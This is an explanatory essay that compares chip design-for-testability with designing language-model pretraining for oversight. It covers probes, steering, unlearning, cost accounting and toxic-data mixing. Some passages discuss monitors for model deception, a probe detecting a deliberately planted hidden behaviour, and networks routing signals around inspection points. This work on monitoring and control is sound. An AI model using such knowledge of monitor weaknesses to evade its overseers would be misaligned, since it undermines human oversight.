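# Designing pretraining so that language models are easier to oversee and correct later

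## How chips are designed to be tested, and what would correspond in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Its developers choose the network's layout, the training text, and the quantity that training should minimise. Training then sets the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the network does. Nobody writes these numbers by hand or can tell what the model has learned just by looking at them. Developers who want to check a model for dangerous behaviour, or correct one behaviour without changing others, usually have to work with a finished network that nobody designed to be inspected.

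Chip makers ran into a similar problem in the 1970s and responded with design for testability, which means adding circuitry to a chip so that engineers can read and set its internal state during testing. The extra circuitry takes up area, slows the chip and contributes nothing to its ordinary work. For a language model, the comparable decisions would mostly be made in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and would concern the text, any labels on it, the training objective and the architecture. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) drew the comparison while trying out a component meant to make networks easier to read, describing its researchers as both reverse engineers and "the hardware designers".

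### Why the inside of a chip is hard to reach

A digital chip consists mostly of logic gates, which combine ones and zeros, and flip-flops, memory cells that each hold one bit and can take in a new one when the clock ticks. A tester can touch only the chip's external pins. Before 1970 a package had perhaps one gate for every two or three pins, according to *Introduction to Testable Design*, a chapter of *Built In Test for VLSI*. By 1980 the ratio was approaching twenty gates per pin. Circuits became much cheaper, but testing took a growing share of their cost because engineers had less and less access to what was inside. Phillip Writer, of the Naval Electronics Laboratory Center in San Diego, coined the term "design for testability" in 1975.

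Two properties describe how hard it is to test a chip's internal nodes. Abraham's *Design for Testability* (2020) defines controllability as the ability to set an internal node to a particular value through the chip's inputs, and observability as the ability to determine an internal value by setting the inputs and watching the outputs. Engineers can put rough numbers on both. The *Design for Testability* chapter of *VLSI Test Principles and Architectures* sets out one scheme, SCOAP, in which higher scores mean more effort. Every input pin has a controllability of 1, and the scores build up gate by gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so the score for forcing a 1 out of a two-input gate is the sum of the two inputs' scores plus 1, or 3 if both inputs are pins. Forcing a 0 needs only one input at 0, so its score is the lower of the two inputs' scores plus 1, or 2 for the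 same gate. Scores can grow large for nodes many gates away from the input pins.

*Good Controllability and Observability Do Not Guarantee Good Testability* (1983) pointed out that it is easy to find faults that are difficult or impossible to detect despite good (low) scores for controllability and observability.

Flip-flops make a chip harder to test because their contents depend on what the chip did earlier. To get three of them into a chosen state, a tester has to find a sequence of inputs that puts them there through the circuit's normal operation. The tester then needs another sequence to carry the effect of a defect out to a pin. During the 1980s, test writers who relied on simulating faults could not get past 80% fault coverage, the share of possible faults that a set of tests detects. Case-by-case fixes to the circuit helped, but *VLSI Test Principles and Architectures* describes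 exceeding 90% as quite difficult even with them.

### Scan design, step by step

Scan design is the remedy that prevailed. Williams and Angell proposed it in 1973, according to UMBC's lecture notes *Design for Testability and Scan*. The Japanese company NEC introduced its own version two years later. At IBM, Ed Eichelberger proposed a variant that tolerates timing variations between chips. It quickly became the company's preferred method, according to *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000).

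The designer puts a multiplexer, a two-way switch, in front of each flip-flop. In normal mode, the flip-flop takes its next bit from the surrounding logic. In test mode, it takes the bit held by the previous flip-flop, so all the flip-flops form one long chain, called a shift register. At each clock tick, every bit moves one place along the chain, a new bit enters from a scan-in pin, and the last bit leaves through a scan-out pin.

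Take a circuit with three flip-flops and a suspected stuck-at fault, a defect that holds one node permanently at 0 or at 1. Suppose the fault shows itself only when a certain input pin is at 0, the second flip-flop holds 1 and the third holds 0. The test then goes like this:

1. The tester switches to test mode and shifts bits in until the second flip-flop holds 1 and the third holds 0.
2. The tester sets the input pin to 0.
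3. The tester switches to normal mode for a single clock pulse. The logic computes its answer from these values, and the first flip-flop captures the bit that the fault would corrupt.
4. The tester switches back to test mode, shifts all three bits out and compares them with the bits that a sound chip would produce.

The next pattern shifts in while the previous result shifts out, but the procedure is still slow. Applying 500 patterns to 2,000 flip-flops takes (500 + 2) × 2,000 + 500 + 4 = 1,004,504 clock periods, including a check of the chain itself, according to the lecture notes from UMBC. Designers shorten the test by splitting the flip-flops among several chains.

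The standard estimate of the hardware cost comes from counting gates. Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *Design for Testability (DFT)*, count an ordinary flip-flop as ten gates and a scan flip-flop as fourteen, so each conversion adds four:

gate overhead = 4 × scan flip-flops / (gates + 10 × flip-flops)

A chip with 100,000 gates of logic and 2,000 flip-flops, or 120,000 gates in total, gains another 8,000 gates, an increase of 6.7%. The chip also becomes slower, because the multiplexer adds about two gate delays to the path that signals take in normal operation, and the extra connection at each flip-flop's output adds a loading penalty of about 5–6%.

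The formula leaves out wiring, and the actual overhead can be much higher on a small chip with many flip-flops. Agrawal and Bushnell give measurements for a 2,000-gate chip whose flip-flops occupy nearly half of its cell area. A straightforward scan layout enlarged the chip by 16.9% and cut its clock rate by 13%. A layout with better placement of the scan chain reduced those figures to 11.9% and 9%.

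The benefit of scan is clearest in their figures for a circuit named S5378, which has 2,781 gates and 179 flip-flops. Without scan, the test-generating software ran for 5,533 seconds and its tests caught 70.0% of 4,603 possible faults. With scan it ran for 5 seconds and its tests caught 99.1%. But scan also increased the number of gates by 15.7% and lengthened the test sequence from 414 clock periods to 105,662.

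EE Times' *The history and future of scan design* (2005), an article by staff of the design-software company Synopsys, recounts that designers objected for years to the area and delay that scan added, and stopped objecting only when circuit-layout software began to insert it automatically. By 2005 some libraries of standard parts no longer offered a flip-flop without scan, even though attackers can use the scan chain to extract encryption keys, as Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers* reported.

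### Training stages and what goes on inside a model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of how developers train a language model because the institute published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then mid-training on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then a short stage on long documents. Post-training turned the models into assistants using worked examples, preferences between answers, and rewards. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total.

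Training time is split a little less unevenly than tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Developers also divide training into stages differently. SmolLM3, another open model, had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion of mid-training. Token counts are a rough guide to influence, since a short stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But post-training starts from internal structure formed in the earlier stages, so anyone who wants that structure to be different has to act before post-training.

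While a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Elhage and colleagues compare the model's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for.

A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations, which researchers call a linear representation. For example, subtracting the activations for "woman" from those for "man" gives a rough gender direction. To measure how much of a concept is present, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. With activations (3, 1) and a direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. In real models, the same calculation uses thousands of numbers.

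A probe finds such a direction from examples. To detect French, for instance, a researcher could run a thousand French and a thousand English sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a probe, which is a simple classifier that here gives French a positive score and English a negative one. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations at that layer contain information about which of the two languages the text is in, but the probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

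The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. This would make the directions harder to handle than if each had its own dimension. For example, three concepts could share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the second concept is active, at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. The network can discard small errors like this by ignoring negative readings. But if the first two concepts are both active at strength 1, the reading along the first direction is 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing dimensions is worthwhile as long as most concepts are absent most of the time. A single neuron (one number in the list) may then respond to several unrelated things, such as cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron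 Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons more usable than this suggests.

Researchers try to undo the packing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of a finished model in a smaller training run. One half converts an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the other half rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from only a few features. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic reported extracting millions of features from the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to a picture of it.

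The best-known example of steering also uses that feature. Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. When researchers strengthened the bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

### Where the comparison holds

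Activations correspond to the bits in the flip-flops, a probe resembles shifting a state out, and steering resembles shifting one in. Scan design was invented to provide physical access to a chip's state, but anyone who runs a model on their own machines can already copy out and overwrite every activation without added circuitry.

An engineer who reads a 1 in a chip's second flip-flop can look up that bit's function in a diagram. A researcher who reads a language model's internal state has, in Anthropic's description, a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning". Observability and controllability therefore need new definitions for models. Observability is how reliably people can read a concept or mechanism from the model's internals, and controllability is how reliably an intervention changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. By that definition, the bridge experiment gave researchers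 poor control despite its strong effect, because Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost any query.

The economic argument carries over better than one might expect. Anthropic judged that finding a full set of features with the technique it had would take vastly more computation than training the model. If recovering meaning afterwards takes that much, it could be worth spending more on training to have concepts in known places. The resistance carries over too, since Elhage and colleagues thought that asking companies to spend millions of dollars more for a model of equal performance would be "a tough sell", however large the gain in interpretability.

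### Where it fails

Step four of the scan test has no general counterpart in a language model. Software can work out from a chip's circuit diagram which bits a sound chip must shift out, and one wrong bit is enough to reject the chip. Nobody has such a diagram for a language model. If a probe for deception reads 2.6 on some answer, researchers usually have no independent way to know what it should read. They can check the probe on cases where they know the truth, for example by instructing a model to lie, but they then have to assume that it works equally well on the deception they care about, which they did not stage.

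A manufacturing fault is also a departure from a design, whereas an unwanted behaviour in a model comes from processors correctly executing the weights that training produced. Test coverage is therefore hard to define for a model. The 99.1% coverage for S5378 is meaningful because engineers could list all 4,603 stuck-at faults in advance. No one can list all the bad behaviours a model might have learned, so there is no total from which to calculate a percentage.

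Chip engineers know a version of this problem. *The NASA ASIC Guide* warns that stuck-at tests can confirm that a counter has eight registers wired according to the schematic, but not that the counter in the schematic handles overflow properly. Checking that takes functional tests, which the design software of the time could not generate automatically. Most of what overseers want to know about a language model is similar to whether the counter handles overflow properly.

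Chips also differ from language models in that a circuit does not adapt to the test hardware added to it. Designers add scan to a circuit they have already verified, and in normal mode the flip-flops still store the same bits. A pretraining measure acts on a network that is still changing, and training favours whatever lowers the prediction error, including ways of bypassing the access point.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this. To encourage one concept per neuron, they replaced the formula that a layer applies to its neurons' values with one that preserves a signal on a single neuron and shrinks a signal spread over many. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) comes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) drops to a quarter of its size. On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales all the values together, restored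 performance. But rescaling also enlarges the spread-out signals that the new formula had shrunk, and the team concluded that the network was probably still carrying some concepts as spread-out signals, in values too small for a person inspecting neurons to notice.

In blind ratings of models with up to 40 layers, evaluators could quickly find a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. At 64 layers, the gap narrowed to 42% against 33%. The team later cautioned in the paper that the ratings used only the passages where a neuron fired most strongly. Further experiments had made them doubt that those passages were a good guide to the rest of the neuron's activity, especially once designers begin optimising for the ratings.

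## Setting requirements and measuring access and cost

The goal of making a model "easier to oversee" is too vague to design for or test until the designer names a task, the text to test on, a threshold to meet and how much the developer will give up to meet it. Chip engineers found that a chip can have good observability scores and still have undetectable faults, so a requirement should specify what overseers must be able to do, and scores should count only as evidence that they can do it.

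The table gives a sample requirement for each of four tasks. The thresholds are illustrative, and a developer would set the actual ones according to the harm a failure could cause.

| Task | Sample requirement | Measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | A probe flags 95% of texts about nerve agents and 1% of other texts | Detection and false-alarm rates on text from new sources | Whether the model uses the concept |
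| Explaining an output | The predicted effect of suppressing a concept is within 0.5 of the real effect | Prediction error, and the share of the output explained | Whether the concept's name is accurate |
| Changing a behaviour | Steering fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils at most 1% of the right ones | Correction and disruption rates | Damage outside the tested task |
| Removing knowledge | Relearning takes at least 80% of the training that a model without the knowledge would need | Forget loss, retain loss and training needed to relearn | Faster ways of relearning that nobody tried |

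Every row compares a design with an ordinary model of similar ability, examined with equally good tools. Probes and steering already work to some degree on ordinary models, so only improvement over that baseline counts in a design's favour.

### Detecting a concept

A probe gives each text a score, and the overseer flags every text above some cut-off. The detection rate is the flagged share of texts that contain the concept, and the false-alarm rate is the flagged share of texts that don't. Lowering the cut-off raises both. Researchers often summarize this trade-off in one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

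A probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor monitor if the concept is rare. Suppose that 100 texts in a million discuss nerve agents. The probe in the table catches 95 of them, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 texts, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

A flexible probe may also succeed by memorising its examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher assigns random labels to the same inputs and trains a second probe on them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If the probes score 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, selectivity is only 5 points, which is weak evidence that the activations encode the concept.

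### Why a concept can be present but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain some information. Later layers may ignore it, for instance because it is left over from an earlier step of the computation. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, they remove the probe's direction from the activations and watch for a change in behaviour. For activations h and a probe direction w, the edited activations are:

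h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the earlier example, activations (3, 1) gave a reading of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which gives a reading of 0.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied this test to a task with a known correct computation. They trained small two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must know which open bracket came last. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The models relied instead on attention, which lets one position in a text draw information from another. Blocking the single link to the matching open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7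 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 1.4 points.

Amnesic probing can also miss information that a model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may stay unchanged after the information is removed because the model holds a second copy or reaches the same answer by another route. In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the directions they had removed do play some part in computing where attention goes.

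The gap also appears in a much larger model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model that they instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

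When a model makes an error that an overseer would want to correct, it can still contain relevant information that it failed to use. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% by chance.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. It found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A probe's failure to recover a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept has no influence on the model's output.

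The gap between reading and control seems to vary by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested how well researchers could read and alter relations between broader and narrower concepts. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, scored fairly well on both. In Qwen3 14B, researchers could often read the relations well but had only weak control over them. This gives some hope that design choices could narrow the gap, but the models differ in too many ways to show which choices would.

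A monitor that only raises alarms may need only evidence that the relevant information is present in the model. Barez and colleagues describe probes that detected a deliberately planted hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, without any account of the mechanism behind it. Explaining or changing an output requires evidence that the model uses the information to produce that output.

### Explaining an output

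Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has proposed a standard for explanations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give five conditions that a model's training should satisfy:

1. **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes those variables.
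3. **Validity:** the changes used as tests put the model in states that its training covered.
4. **Interpretation:** the description that people read matches what each variable encodes.
5. **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The agreement condition concerns the logit, the score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If Δℓ is the observed change in a logit after an intervention, Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation predicted, and ξ is the tolerance, then agreement requires:

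|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

Suppose a model gives the token "goal" a logit of 4.0 after the words "The striker scored a". The explanation attributes 2.4 of this to a football concept, 0.6 to a storytelling concept and 1.0 to an unexplained remainder. It predicts that suppressing the football concept will lower the logit by 2.4. The researcher suppresses it, runs the model again and gets a logit of 1.9, a drop of 2.1. The error is 0.3, so the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.2. The two named concepts account for 3.0 of the original 4.0, so the explanation's coverage is 75%.

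Barez and colleagues list two ways to summarize such errors over many cases, the correlation between predicted and actual effects and the mean size of the error. If an explanation predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 where the real ones are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but the mean error is 2. The correlation is good enough for ranking causes by importance, but an overseer who needs to know how far to turn something down also needs the mean error.

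Validity rules out a common way of measuring how much a word mattered, which is to replace it with zeros or a random token. An ordinary model may never have seen such an input in training, so its response may be a poor measure of the word's importance. Masking is a fairer test for a model that regularly saw masked words in training, because that model has learned to recognize a missing word.

An explanation can satisfy the first three conditions and still mislead people. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader would be wrong about what had changed.

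Coverage is easy to overstate. Madsen and colleagues built a concept module into their own model, Steerling-8B, and measured the module's share of each logit as:

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

Here K is the contribution of concepts that another language model had named before training, U is the contribution of concepts that Steerling-8B formed without labels, and R is the remainder. Steerling-8B scored 0.876, but the score includes U even though those concepts had no names in advance. For example, if K = 1, U = 4 and R = 1, the formula gives 83%, while the named concepts contribute only 17%. K should therefore be reported separately when a requirement concerns human understanding.

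The most direct way to test an explanation is to measure whether it helps people. Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and measuring the difference in accuracy. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may not make sense to a doctor or a lawyer.

### Changing a behaviour

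Steering can fix some answers and break others, so it needs two rates. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used them to judge attempts to correct a model's mistakes in medical triage:

correction rate = wrong answers that become right / answers that were wrong before

disruption rate = right answers that become wrong / answers that were right before

The two rates are easy to misread because the correction rate is a share of the model's wrong answers, while the disruption rate is a share of its right answers. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, an intervention with a correction rate of 40% and a disruption rate of 6% fixes 40 answers and spoils 54. For a given correction rate, the more accurate the model was to begin with, the lower the disruption rate has to be for the intervention to fix more answers than it spoils.

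Any large enough disturbance will change some answers, and a few will improve by luck. The random-direction control measures this effect by repeating the experiment with a random direction of the same length and comparing the results. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of an OLMo model's outputs in a category labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. At the lower strength, steering one way along the probe's direction put the share 23.7 points above the random result, and steering the other way put it 17.8 points below, so most of the effect came from the chosen direction.

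One random direction may be unusual, so it is better to draw several and report their spread. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) did this with ten random directions in one set of experiments on a model that writes programs. In another of the paper's experiments, researchers optimised a direction to make the tokens of correct programs more likely. Adding it cut the number of programs that passed their tests from 15 to 5 out of 30. Random directions left 14 or 15 passing, so the size of the disturbance alone could not explain the damage.

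Checking which way the answers change also helps. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that mattered most to both the probe and the model, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model became more likely to say "False" but no more accurate. Judged by flip rate, this would look like strong control, but correction and disruption rates would show that removing the features corrected little on balance.

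The definition of controllability for models also requires that nothing else changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from one language to another. It checked for side effects by measuring repetition and diversity in the text and by testing the models on 200 school science questions. Barez and colleagues propose a single score, specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If steering moves the target by 20 points and each of four controls by 5, specificity is 20/40, or 0.5. The score depends on which controls the researcher thought to include.

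### Removing knowledge

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Forget loss is its loss on text about the knowledge developers want to remove, and retain loss is its loss on all other text. Removal should raise forget loss and leave retain loss unchanged.

The natural target for forget loss is the loss of a model trained without the material, not the highest loss possible. A model that never studied virology can still predict many words in a virology article from its general knowledge of English and biology. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses a model trained without the forgotten data as its reference, for classifiers rather than language models, and warns against simply minimising accuracy on that data. A much worse score than the reference can mean that the model has learned to fail on the topic while still recognising it.

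How much a model has forgotten also depends on its starting score. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores models' answers about the forgotten material and notes that a final score of 0.2 is excellent if the original model scored 0.9, but mediocre if it scored 0.4. These are reductions of 78% and 50%. The method then subtracts the fractional loss of quality on retained material, so a model that forgets everything gets no credit.

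Neither loss shows whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but no longer expresses it in the output. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) therefore tests classifiers both at the output and with probes on their internal features. Relearning is a more practical test because it imitates someone trying to recover the knowledge. The tester retrains a copy of the model on the forgotten material and records how quickly performance returns. If a model without the knowledge needs 100 million tokens to reach a given loss and the edited model needs 5 million, most of the knowledge was probably still there.

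The result depends on the training recipe. *Learning with Unlearning* retrains for five passes through the data and compares the whole recovery curve with that of the reference model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) retrains for 100 passes with various step sizes and adds up the error after each pass. A sum is convenient but hides the shape of the curve. An attacker would choose whichever recipe works fastest, so a developer should try several and report the quickest recovery.

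### Stating the capability cost

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters during training. It describes the method as suited to cases where the safety benefit justifies "a certain penalty on compute efficiency". To report such a penalty fairly, a developer has to decide what to hold equal when comparing models. Two models with the same number of parameters can require very different amounts of computation, so a comparison based on parameter count alone can easily hide the penalty.

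Imagine a design that makes activations easier to read by passing them through half of the layers twice. It reuses the same weights, so it adds no parameters, but it needs 50% more computation per token. For an ordinary model, a common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. All the figures below are invented:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss |
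|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.60 |
| Readable design | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.60 |
| Ordinary, trained for longer | 1 billion | 30 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.54 |

The models in the first two rows have the same size, training text and loss, but the readable one takes 50% more compute to train. If the developer had spent that extra compute on training the ordinary model for longer, its loss would have been 0.06 lower than the readable model's. The readable model would also need about 50% more compute for every token it processed after release, which could matter more than the extra training compute if the model were widely used.

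Comparing models at equal loss usually gives the more useful measure of cost, since a developer can convert "50% more compute" into money. A model can match the baseline's loss but be missing a skill, such as arithmetic, so developers should also report benchmark scores.

Extra parameters need similar care, because their share changes with model size. Madsen and colleagues estimate the operations per token for an ordinary model as 6P + 12LdN, where P is the number of parameters excluding the token embeddings, L the number of layers, d the number of activations per layer and N the length of the text. Their module adds 12dn operations for n named concepts, and a further term for unnamed ones. With a fixed list of concepts, the module made up about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% at 8 billion. A small pilot can therefore greatly exaggerate the overhead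 of a fixed component. Madsen and colleagues addressed this by training models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and fitting curves to the results.

Formulas for training compute leave out the compute used for labelling. Madsen and colleagues ran a 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model on 1.5 trillion tokens. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, that comes to 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² they used to train Steerling-8B. This rough estimate excludes building the list of concepts, for which a 24-billion-parameter model tagged 44 million passages. A developer could spread the compute for both steps over several models that share the same labels.

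Finally, a difference in cost or access may be due to chance. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, end with slightly different losses. The gap of 0.06 in the invented example is convincing if ordinary runs vary by 0.005, but very weak evidence if they vary by 0.05. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their analysis with five seeds and resampled data. Features shared by the probe and the model flipped 10.5% of answers (±1.7 points), compared with 5.9% (±1.6) for features that mattered only to the probe. All five repeats used the same finished model, but testing a claim about a pretraining design requires pretraining several models from scratch, which most developers can afford only at small scale.

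## Deciding how much undesirable text to keep in the training data

Developers commonly filter hateful and abusive text out of pretraining data because a model learns to imitate the text it is trained on. But a developer who plans to probe or steer the model later has a reason to keep some of it. A model trained on very little hateful text may represent hatefulness poorly, which would make hatefulness hard to detect and hard to suppress without side effects.

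*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Longpre and colleagues looked at models straight after pretraining. Li and colleagues asked what happens once developers also steer or post-train them.

Dangerous knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, presents a different problem, because there the developer wants the model to stay ignorant.

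### Why a rare concept may be hard to change cleanly

Superposition makes the directions for different concepts overlap, but the amount of overlap may vary. The hypothesis is that training gives common concepts well-separated directions and gives rare concepts directions close to those of others. Steering against a rare concept would then also affect the concepts close to it. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8. Moving the activations 5 units away from toxicity also lowers their component along the medical vocabulary direction by 4. If the dot product were 0.2, that component would fall by only 1.

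Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept. For directions v of length 1:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

They take the absolute value because opposite directions are just as hard to separate as identical ones. Pushing one down pushes the other up by the same amount.

In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If the directions are instead at 0, 80 and 100 degrees, the first concept's entanglement drops to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94. The hypothesis is that a common concept gets a direction with low entanglement, like the first one here.

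A result called the Welch bound limits how well any layout can do. If N concepts share M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the most entangled concept has an entanglement of at least:

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is √(8 / 44), or about 0.43. No layout of 12 directions in 4 dimensions reaches the bound, so the true minimum is a little higher. The bound applies only to the worst-placed concept, and any single concept can do better if others do worse.

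Li and colleagues chose these numbers to match an experiment on tiny models with four activations per position. The training data came from three artificial sources, each with four distinct sequences, for a total of 12 features. They reduced one source's share of the data and trained ten models at each setting. Features from the other sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the minimum. Features from the rare source were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that of the others as the source's share of the data grew.

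The team measured entanglement only in these tiny models. In a real language model, nobody knows how many concepts there are or which direction represents each one.

### Frequency and linear representations of facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a link between frequency in the pretraining data and control over a model's answers, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They studied factual relations, such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they fit a linear map to eight examples, from the model's activations for the first item ("France") to those that produce the second ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit activations and counted how often the model switched to the intended answer.

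Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated with how often the two items appeared together in the training text (correlation of 0.82). The average success rate passed 90% at about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. How early a relation passed the threshold made little difference in the two OLMo models, which the team could examine at several points in training.

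A model can also recall facts that are hard to edit reliably. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits to that relation worked only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training data.

These are correlations, and common relations may also be simpler than rare ones for reasons unrelated to frequency. Toxicity is also a quality of a whole passage, unlike a pairing of two names. But if the number of examples matters more than their share of the corpus, a corpus of trillions of tokens may contain enough examples of a concept even when those examples are a tiny fraction of the text.

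### Adding 4chan posts to the training text

Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the team trained each version twice with different random seeds. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so adding toxic text did not displace clean text but did increase the total, from 20.1 billion tokens in the clean version to as many as 25.7 billion.

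General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed at 51–52%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens scored between 31.2% and 32.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the scores could not have fallen much even if the models had lost knowledge.

To test whether toxic text improved the model's representation of toxicity, the team trained a probe on each of its 384 attention heads to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only slightly higher in the version trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean version (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.7–1.2 percentage points).

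The larger difference was at the top of the range, where the 4chan version had more heads with unusually high accuracy. This matters for steering because the team's method alters only the best 30 heads. The team also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each version's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic words in the 4chan version, compared with about 6 in the clean version.

### Steering at equal cost

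The team then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, while steering them away from toxicity at three strengths. An automated rater, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The loss in the table is each model's loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering reduced general quality.

| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
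|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

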